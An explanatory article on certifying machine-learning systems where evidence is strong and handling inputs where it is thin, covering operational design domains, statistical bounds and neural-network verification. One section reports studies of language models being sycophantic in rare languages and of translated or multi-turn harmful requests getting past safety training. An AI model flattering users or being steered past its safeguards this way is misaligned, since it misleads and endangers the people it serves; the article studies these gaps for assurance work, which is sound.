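# Uneven assurance: certifying AI systems in some input regions and governing their behaviour in the rest

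## What it means for assurance to be uneven

Assurance means justifying a claim that a system will behave acceptably. Engineers have long done this for bridges, reactors and flight controls, and they now attempt it for machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not cause certain harms, or will cause them only very rarely, such as once in a million demands. Those reasons are usually stronger for some inputs than for others, which makes the assurance uneven. For example, a camera-based landing aid might have thousands of successful tests for clear days and almost none for low sun on a wet runway.

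The input space of a system is the set of everything it could receive, such as every image a camera could produce or every request a user could type. A region is any describable part of that space, such as daylight images from within three nautical miles of a runway. The *assured region* is the set of inputs for which there is a proof, a statistical bound or adequate test evidence that the system behaves acceptably. The *weakly covered region* is the set of inputs that the system may receive but for which such evidence is thin or missing. Both terms describe the evidence rather than the system's performance, so a region that nobody has examined is weakly covered even if the model is right on every input in it.

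### How an average conceals a weak region

Developers often report a single error rate for a whole system, and that figure can look respectable while one region is very bad. Suppose that 98% of requests fall in a region where the system errs 0.5% of the time, and the other 2% in a region where it errs 30% of the time. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by use:

0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0049 + 0.0060 = 0.0109

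The overall error rate is 1.09%. The small region receives 2% of requests but accounts for 55% of the errors. If it grows to 20% of use, perhaps because the company has started selling in another country, the overall rate becomes 0.80 × 0.005 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.064, or 6.4%. That is nearly six times what the developer measured, although the model and its error rate in each region haven't changed.

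This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs or labels (the correct answers attached to examples) in use and those in training or certification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. Developers train an imaging system on data from a university hospital, and then another hospital starts using it for a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

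Random testing may miss the weak region. A random sample of 100 requests from the original mix has about a 13% chance of containing none from that region. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 20. If the system fails on 6 of those 20, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate in the region is between 12% and 54%. That is enough to raise an alarm, but only if the tester counts errors by region, which requires having already thought of this region.

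### What each form of assurance establishes

A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence available for a region because it covers every input there, including those nobody has tried. But it establishes only the property that someone wrote down. For image classifiers, that property is typically that the answer stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the pixels, which does not show that the answer was right. Richer properties are hard even to state. The National Academies point out, for example, that it is unclear how to formally specify that an image contains a car.

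A statistical bound is weaker and usually much easier to obtain. The tester draws inputs at random from the region as it occurs in use, counts the failures and calculates an upper limit on the error rate. If 3,000 inputs produce no failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, since a system with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The limit applies to the average over the region; without further assumptions, no amount of sampling gives a useful guarantee for each input. Bloomfield and Rushby add conditions that are hard to meet. The sample must match the real pattern of use, the procedure that marks each test as a pass or a failure must be correct, and the future must be like the past.

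Testing alone is impractical for the most critical systems. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is roughly even. Civil aviation aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation, supporting that figure by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Aircraft makers reach it by combining tests with a thorough understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for machine learning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) try to gain part of it by examining the internal features of a model that locates runways,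 though they accept that a full account of a deep neural network is not yet possible.

Test evidence, in the everyday sense, is a record of chosen cases that the system handled properly. Test engineers pick hard cases on purpose, which helps them expose faults but makes their tests poor at estimating a failure rate, because the tests don't contain hard cases in the proportions of real use. A pass shows that the system worked on that input. Extending the conclusion to neighbouring inputs requires assuming that the model behaves smoothly between the tested points, which is difficult to ensure for some learning algorithms. A model can also pass for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A test set full of bears in snow would not have exposed this fault.

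A design statement sets out the conditions a system is meant for. It is not evidence of performance, though it is easily mistaken for it. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires an automated valet parking feature, which parks a car without a driver, to be able to carry out the driving task "within the limits of its restricted ODD" and at no more than 30 km/h. That clause places a duty on the manufacturer, and the tests that the regulation prescribes determine whether a given car fulfils it.

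### Three sets that are easy to confuse

ODD stands for *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as weather, place, speed or type of request. The term comes from the car industry, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from an industry standard for driving automation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires manufacturers to specify the domain's geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses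 "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for a more detailed description of the conditions for the machine-learning component, because a system-level description is usually too coarse for choosing training data.

An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which a particular model is in fact correct, whether or not they resemble its training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as

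D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the model's answer for the input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer. If the developers retrain the model, its scope will probably change, while its operational design domain can stay exactly as it was.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which these sets differ. Its model is trained to draw a box around the runway in an image from a landing aircraft. The operational design domain requires the aircraft to be inside a "landing cone", between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with limits on sideways offset, roll, pitch and yaw. The image must show one runway, fully visible and with distinctive markings, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

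An image taken from two nautical miles out on a clear day by an out-of-focus camera meets all of those conditions, because none of them concerns the state of the camera. It is still out-of-distribution, since the team trained the model on synthetic images without that defect. When the researchers added a moderate amount of this kind of blur to their test images, the share on which the model made an error rose from 20% to 42%.

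An image in light fog is outside the operational design domain and out-of-distribution, but it may be well inside the model scope. The model was right on about 75% of the test images with added light fog and about 70% of those with added heavy fog.

The more worrying case for safety is a sharp, sunny image, much like the training images, on which the model misses the runway or misplaces the bounding box. Such an image is inside the operational design domain and in-distribution, but outside the model scope. The 20% error rate on unaltered test images gives some idea of how common these failures can be, although some of those images were outside the landing cone.

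An image can also be in-distribution but outside the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues used a public dataset with 12,212 training images, kept the roughly 64% that fell inside the landing cone, and discarded the rest. If they had kept the rest, an image taken from too far out or at too steep an angle would have resembled the training data while breaking the stated conditions.

These boundaries are less exact in practice. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a standard classifier step by step, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no clear step at which the images stopped being in-distribution. The model scope has an exact definition, but applying it to a new input requires already knowing the correct answer. The scope also depends on what counts as correct. Dario and colleagues accept a box only if the area it shares with the true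 box is at least 70% of the area that the two cover together. With the more usual threshold of 50%, the same model would have a larger scope. Valentin and colleagues instead use "model scope" to mean the images in which the model has found enough of the features that matter for the task, because a monitor can check for those features during a landing.

The assured region is the part of the input space where somebody can produce the evidence, which makes it distinct from all of these sets. The operational design domain is where the system is intended to operate, the in-distribution set depends on the training data, and the model scope is a fact about the model that possibly nobody knows.

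### Why the evidence is uneven

Much of the unevenness comes from a shortage of data. The landing cone has six parameters. Dividing each into ten steps gives a million combinations, not counting differences in runway, surroundings or light. Dario and colleagues had 6,410 training images, from 22 runways. Even if every image fell in a different combination, more than 99% of the combinations would have no image. A model that interpolates well does not need an image for each combination, but there must be evidence that it interpolates well.

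Rare conditions make the shortage worse. To get 3,000 test inputs from a region that makes up 2% of use, a tester who samples at random needs about 150,000 inputs. For a condition that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, the total is 300 million. Developers therefore simulate rare and dangerous situations, but this introduces a new distribution shift between the simulated and the real. Some conditions are also missing because nobody thought to collect or simulate them. The National Academies stress that many safety-critical systems operate in an open world, where new kinds of object, vehicle or disease will appear even within the operating conditions the designers specified.

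When a model cannot reduce errors everywhere, ordinary training then favours the common cases, because it minimises the average error over the training set. In the example of the two regions, cutting the large region's error rate by 0.1 percentage points improves the average as much as cutting the small region's by 4.9 points. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly for this reason, and recommend that developers set and verify a separate accuracy target for each operating scenario. These targets help only in the scenarios that developers have listed.

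Proof needs no examples of rare cases, but existing methods handle only restricted classes of change to an input and, in the National Academies' assessment, do not scale to large, deep networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, and random tests cover rare inputs least.

### Two separate questions

Uneven assurance is not in itself a defect. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes assurance as evidence that a system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and argues that the effort should be in proportion to the risk. A valet-parking feature, for example, does not need to be proven safe on a motorway. The danger arises when people do not know where the evidence stops, or when the system keeps operating the same way beyond that point.

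It helps to ask separately where a system is assured and what it should do elsewhere, because developers can answer one question well and the other badly. They might map the boundary carefully and still have no safe action beyond it, since an aircraft on final approach cannot just stop. A car in a parking garage usually can stop, but that helps little if its sensors fail to register that it has left its operating conditions. The European Commission's valet-parking rules treat the two questions separately. One clause covers performance within the operational design domain. A different part covers the domain's boundaries and requires a car with recognised damage to go directly to a "minimal risk condition", which in a parking garage normally means standing still.

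## Stating where the system is assured to work

To define a region, engineers can list the conditions that could affect performance, set a range for each, work out which ones the system can measure while running, and compare the training and test data with the ranges. The result is an operational design domain precise enough for someone else to check. Tests and proofs depend on it, because nobody can bound the error rate for "normal landings" without first defining which landings count as normal.

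### Conditions for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues took the conditions for their runway detector from an earlier specification of the same landing task. Six ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude define the landing cone. The other conditions concern the runway, the light and the weather.

| Condition | Stated limit | Source during a landing | Recorded in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
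| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Satellite navigation | Yes |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | Satellite navigation | Yes |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Satellite navigation | Yes |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors | Yes |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Inertial sensors | Yes |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors | Yes |
| Markings | Distinctive, such as a centreline | Airport records | Runway's identity only |
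| Number of runways | Only one whose cone contains the aircraft | Position and a runway map | Position and runway's identity |
| View | Whole runway visible | The image itself | No |
| Light | Clear daylight | Clock and position | Estimated time of day |
| Weather | No fog, rain or similar | Weather reports | No |

The sensors in the first six rows are the kinds that Dario and colleagues assume, and the sources in the other rows are plausible. Because two of the position limits are angles, the permitted space narrows towards the runway. The lateral limit allows the aircraft up to about 390 metres to either side at three nautical miles, but only about 10 metres at the near end.

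The third column shows where the boundary will be hard to enforce. Only the image shows whether the whole runway is visible, so a separate check on that condition would have to do part of the model's task of interpreting the image.

For the fourth step, the team checked its public dataset, LARD, against the landing cone. Each synthetic training image comes from Google Earth Studio and is recorded with the position and attitude of the imagined aircraft. Of the 12,212 images, 7,868 fell inside the cone, and the team discarded the other 4,344. The team did not check weather or lighting because LARD does not record them, so the claim that the images show clear daylight relies on how the generator works.

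The team then divided the remaining images by runway, using 6,410 for training and 1,458, from five other runways, for validation. Images of the same runway look so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in both sets and made the model appear better than it was.

Filtering establishes that every image lies in the region, but parts of the region may still have no images. The six parameters have far too many combinations to check them all, so a tester could check the parameters two at a time. There are 15 pairs, and dividing each parameter into ten steps gives 100 cells per pair, with an average of 64 training images per cell. An empty cell would reveal a gap, such as a lack of images that combine a steep descent with a strong roll. Even if every cell had images, the check would not cover combinations of three or more parameters, or conditions missing from the list, such as the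 terrain around the runway.

Even a carefully checked boundary may not separate the inputs the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Dario and colleagues also applied the cone to 2,212 test images of 79 other runways, and it excluded about a fifth of them. The model's error rate, calculated from their figures, was 22% on the excluded images and 20% on the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

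### What European guidance asks for

Under the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, developers use the design domain to select, collect and prepare the training data, and later to monitor the data that the system receives in operation. EASA considers a correct and complete definition of the domain necessary for good datasets, so developers first refine the conditions defined for the system into conditions for the component, and then derive the data requirements from those.

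EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second notice for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. This issue extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA still called it "proposed" in a September 2026 conference paper. In that paper, EASA also suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants, among other things, where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones.

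The hard part is the refinement from system to component. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on it. For a landing aircraft, some of the refinement can be done with geometry. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from three nautical miles by a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,000 pixels across, is about 7 pixels wide in the image, and about 260 pixels wide at the near end of the cone. An engineer can turn the distance range into a range of runway sizes in the image and check whether the training data covers it.

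No such formula exists for fog, glare or a dirty lens. Dario and colleagues added fog and blur to their test images, but the recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a check against the landing cone could not detect the change. They also point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions of a task. EASA's demand for a complete definition is hardest to meet in those cases.

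One response is to describe the domain through the data from the start. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for aviation and contrasts it with the practice for road vehicles, where developers build the domain from driving scenarios.

### A map for a language model

For a chatbot, which has no altitude or roll angle, developers can list features of a conversation that might affect its behaviour, such as the language, the topic, the number of turns and whether the user mixes languages. Software can count the turns exactly and usually identify the language of a long message. It needs a classifier to identify the topic, and that classifier may itself be weak in rare languages.

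Language is a good condition to map first, because developers have designed most safety training around English and a few other widely used languages. This training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) and concluded that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. In a 2023 experiment they cite, translating harmful requests into rare languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages.

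Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, carried out the equivalent of the LARD check in August 2026, auditing 20 safety datasets for Hausa (few resources), Swahili (more) and French (many). For each of the 25 language-specific parts of these datasets, they recorded which of six kinds of harm it covered and how its makers produced the text. Native text is text that people wrote in the language itself.

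| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

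Native text covers two of the six harms in Hausa and four each in Swahili and French. The gaps matter because people often refer to self-harm and sex through idioms that a translation from English will not contain. The amount of text available in a language does not fully explain which harms are covered. Swahili has native data on misinformation, which French lacks, because researchers collected it around an election.

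A dataset's headline can hide all of this. As Onuoha and colleagues explain, a claim such as "14 languages, 20,000 examples" may mean, for one of the rarer languages, a few hundred machine-translated prompts that a single person checked. Their audit contains several real cases:

- TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its public release contains 300.
- A Swahili collection of 101,014 items merges three older collections, and four of the audited datasets draw on the same pool of tweets. A model that passes tests from two of them has not passed two independent tests.
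- UbuntuGuard, which covers ten African languages, put its Hausa and Swahili material through the same translation process and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, yet its makers released both.

The makers reported language-specific rates of agreement between annotators for only 6 of the 25 parts. Without that rate, a developer cannot tell whether an apparent model error is really due to a doubtful label.

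The map should also show the number of conversation turns. Onuoha and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which about 83% of attempts to misuse a model in Swahili succeeded. A follow-up in 2026 found that developers had largely blocked attacks that use a single translated message, but longer conversations in rare languages still drew harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Apart from a Swahili set on fraud and data leaks, the only multi-turn safety data the audit found for Hausa and Swahili is synthetic and machine-translated.

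A single annotator graded each part of the audit, and companies may hold better private data. The audit therefore shows only where public evidence is thin. That is enough to call a region weakly covered, but calling a model unsafe there requires measuring the model's behaviour.

### Behaviour in rare languages

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured one kind of behaviour in June 2026. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. The study covers six open models in 38 languages: 19 with plenty of training text, 14 with less, and 5 that are almost absent from the data that teaches models to follow instructions, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The team wrote prompts on 33 topics and gave each one two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed. They then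 computed how likely the model was to produce each reply:

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, which are the word fragments the model processes. Dividing by N stops replies from scoring higher merely because they are short. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply has the higher score. The last two columns below give the rise in that rate, in percentage points, from the well-resourced to the nearly absent languages.

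| Model | Well-resourced | Less-resourced | Nearly absent | Rise, neutral topics | Rise, dangerous topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 12.7 | 13.7 |
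| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 34.6 | 40.9 |

The rise is almost as large on neutral topics, such as technology and entertainment, as on dangerous ones, such as illegal activities and drug use. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on the highest-stakes topics in rare languages.

A less dramatic explanation for the same numbers is that the models understand these languages poorly. A model that understood no Khmer and chose between the replies at random would score 50%, and most of the rates for the nearly absent languages are not far from that. Poor comprehension would also explain why the topic makes so little difference. It is probably not the full explanation, since several models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But under either explanation, these languages lie outside any region where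 the model's safety training can be relied on.

The boundary depends on the model as well as the language. Sarvam-M, which was designed for Indian languages, is slightly less sycophantic in the less-resourced group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, than in the well-resourced one. Its sycophancy rate almost triples in the nearly absent languages. Training can evidently fill particular gaps, but the improvement did not spread beyond the target languages.

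Shah and colleagues also found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen tend to be more sycophantic in languages where their software splits each word into more tokens. Developers could measure the number of tokens per word before running any safety test, which would make it a convenient condition for the map. However, the measure relies on spaces to separate words, so it is doubtful for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the languages that matter most here, which do not normally put spaces between words.

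All six models are small by current standards, and they were tested on choosing between two fixed replies rather than on holding a conversation. A developer of a larger model would need to repeat the measurements on it.

### Boundaries from experts and from data

Experts chose the limits of the landing cone. Software can instead derive a boundary from records of past operation, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) do in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. In their method each recorded condition xᵢ gives nearby conditions a score, which is 1 at the recorded point and falls with distance:

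αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ controls how fast the score falls. The method makes it fall slowly where records are dense and quickly around isolated points. It then combines the scores:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A new condition is inside the boundary if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and two records each give a condition a score of 0.6. The combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so the condition is inside. With only one of those records, it would be outside. Developers set the threshold using held-back records, so that no more than a chosen share of future conditions like the recorded ones will fall outside. If they also have examples that are definitely outside the domain, the method narrows the influence of nearby records until those examples score low.

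Christensen and colleagues tried this on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct domain they already knew. For the part that handles vertical manoeuvres, they had 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain, but it accepted only 59% of the test conditions that were inside. For horizontal manoeuvres, it accepted 46%. The team had set the threshold to exclude 10% of valid conditions, but that figure applies only to conditions like the recorded ones, and the records included none from large parts of the domain.

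A cruder way to draw a boundary from data is to take the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. The hull also includes any gaps between those points. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data and tested points from it, the hull accepted 55% of them. Their own method accepted 4%, and about half a percent once it had examples from the removed region.

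A list of separate ranges has a similar weakness, because it admits every combination of permitted values. The stated ranges allow a roll of 10 degrees three nautical miles from the runway, where it is unremarkable, but also at the near end of the landing cone, where it would be alarming because an aircraft on a normal descent is about eight metres above the ground. Experts can add rules that link conditions, but these are often much harder to write down than the ranges. Experts also leave out some conditions, as with the camera's focus.

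Boundaries learned from data fail in other ways. They include any unsafe condition that appears in the records and exclude any safe condition that never occurred. A boundary learned from all 12,212 LARD images would have included the 4,344 that lie outside the landing cone. The method also becomes less dependable as the number of conditions grows, and the landing cone has six. In a sparse test with five conditions and a fixed threshold, the overlap between the learned region and the true one was at most 3% of their combined volume with the standard setting, and up to 59% with a narrower setting.

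Languages show the same contrast. Under one common expert rule, a language is low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. That puts Swahili in the same group as Hausa, although the audit found clear differences between them. A boundary based on the amount of safety data would make the opposite mistake and rate Swahili too highly, because so many of its datasets reuse the same tweets. Failure rates measured for the particular model in each language are a better basis than either, provided that people who know the language choose which harms to test.

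Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support expert judgement rather than replace it. One way to combine the two is to let experts set the outer limits, which a regulator may later narrow, and to accept a condition only if the records also support it. The developers can next collect data under the conditions that the experts allow but the records do not support.

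## Proving properties over regions of inputs

Once developers have stated where a system should work, they can try to prove that it behaves well on every input in some part of that domain. For a classifier, the usual aim is to prove that its answer stays the same throughout the region. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. The margin of class c at an input x is its lead over the closest rival:

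m(x) = f_c(x) − max f_j(x), taken over every class j other than c

A region certificate is a proof that m(x) > 0 for every x in the region. The region is usually a box, which gives each input value its own range, or a ball, which contains every input within distance ε of a chosen input. For an image, a typical box lets every pixel value rise or fall by up to 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

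Ordinary testing cannot establish that a property holds throughout a region of inputs. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, constructed a network with two inputs and an edit meant to switch off one of its skills. A grid of 40,401 tests and another 300 random ones did not detect the skill. A solver then found that it survived in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart. They also proved that no finite set of tests can rule out such a band if the tests are picked by a fixed procedure with access only to the network's outputs. Random tests can show only that any such band is probably small.

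### Bounding a small network

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the proofs work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, which could be the brightness of two pixels. Its two hidden units apply the ReLU function, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

Class A's score is 2h₁ + 0.7 and class B's score is h₂. The task is to prove that A's score is higher than B's for every input in the square.

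The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each quantity in turn, from the network's inputs to its outputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 1.5. A's score is therefore between 0.7 and 2.7, and B's between 0 and 1.5. With A at its lowest and B at its highest, the margin is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the method fails to prove that A always wins. The negative margin doesn't show that A ever loses, because B reaches 1.5 only when both pixels are fully bright, and A then scores 2.7.

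Linear relaxation does better because it keeps track of how each score depends on the inputs. If the number z going into a ReLU can range from a negative l to a positive u, two straight lines enclose the output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The verifier may choose any α from 0 to 1. With α = 0.375 for the first unit, A scores at least 0.7 + 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The upper line for the second unit shows that B scores at most 0.75(x₁ + x₂). When we subtract B's upper bound from A's lower bound, the inputs cancel and the margin is at least −0.05. This bound is far tighter than −0.8, but it is still negative, so it is not a proof.

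The remaining step is to split the region. The first unit switches on at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cuts the square diagonally in half. Below the line, h₁ is zero, so A scores exactly 0.7 and B at most 0.5, a margin of at least 0.2. Above it, both units are on and the margin is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, which is also at least 0.2. A therefore wins everywhere in the square. Splitting helps because it replaces the loose lines around a unit with the unit's exact behaviour in each half, as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) explains.

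Leading verifiers do the same on networks with many thousands of units. They adjust the α values to tighten the bound and keep splitting until they have proved the property on every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. Each split can double the number of pieces, so the work can grow exponentially. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer. No known method for NP-complete problems stays fast in every case as the problems grow.

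### Joining certified regions

The proof for the square joined two proofs, one for each half. Uddin and colleagues state the general rule that if a property holds on each of several regions, it holds on their union and on any part of it. The proofs can come from different tools, and joining them adds no chance of error because each one is certain. Developers can therefore build an assured region piece by piece and treat any piece on which the verifier fails to prove the property as weakly covered.

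The pieces must cover the whole region, which is practical only when there are few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten slices gives 100,000 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, far more than any computer could check. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on the network's units instead and work on one small box at a time.

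### The collision-avoidance networks

Researchers developed region-by-region proof of neural networks around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They later found that 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes could replace the table. Each network receives five measurements: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

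Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests could not exclude a wrong advisory somewhere between them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a solver to do so. It lets its trial solution break the ReLU rule at some units for a while, then repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of a network's 300 units was often enough to settle the state of all the others. They checked ten properties, including these:

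| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks proved | Networks violating it | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
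| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the property had not allowed for that.

The 41 proofs in the top row took about 110 hours in total. Verifiers have since become much faster. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 pairs of a network and a property at VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per pair. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 139 pairs in which the property holds and 47 in which it fails. PyRAT, one of the three tools, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 pairs.

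These certificates are unusually informative because the inputs are physical quantities, so a box describes a set of encounters that a pilot would recognise, and because most of the properties specify which advice is right or wrong, whereas a robustness certificate establishes only that the answer doesn't change. Designers can also use the lookup table as a reference for the networks. In a hybrid design that Pagetti (2023) outlined, a safety net takes over where the networks do not reproduce the table well.

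### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 cases, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, which suggests that building a strong verifier has become much easier.

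The overall figure hides large differences between tasks. These are the winner's results on nine of the 24:

| Task | Input values | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence filter | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
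| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every case for VGG-16, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change, but it left more than a third open for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers multiply quantities together and apply functions that are hard to bound tightly with straight lines. A lower-placed tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 transformer cases. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, so the benchmark could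 hardly expose a tool that claims to prove false properties. ACT also gave wrong answers on other tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about its perfect score.

Selection also affects the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet rows. The designers discarded the images that a basic linear relaxation could verify, so the results understate what the tools would prove on ordinary images from those sets.

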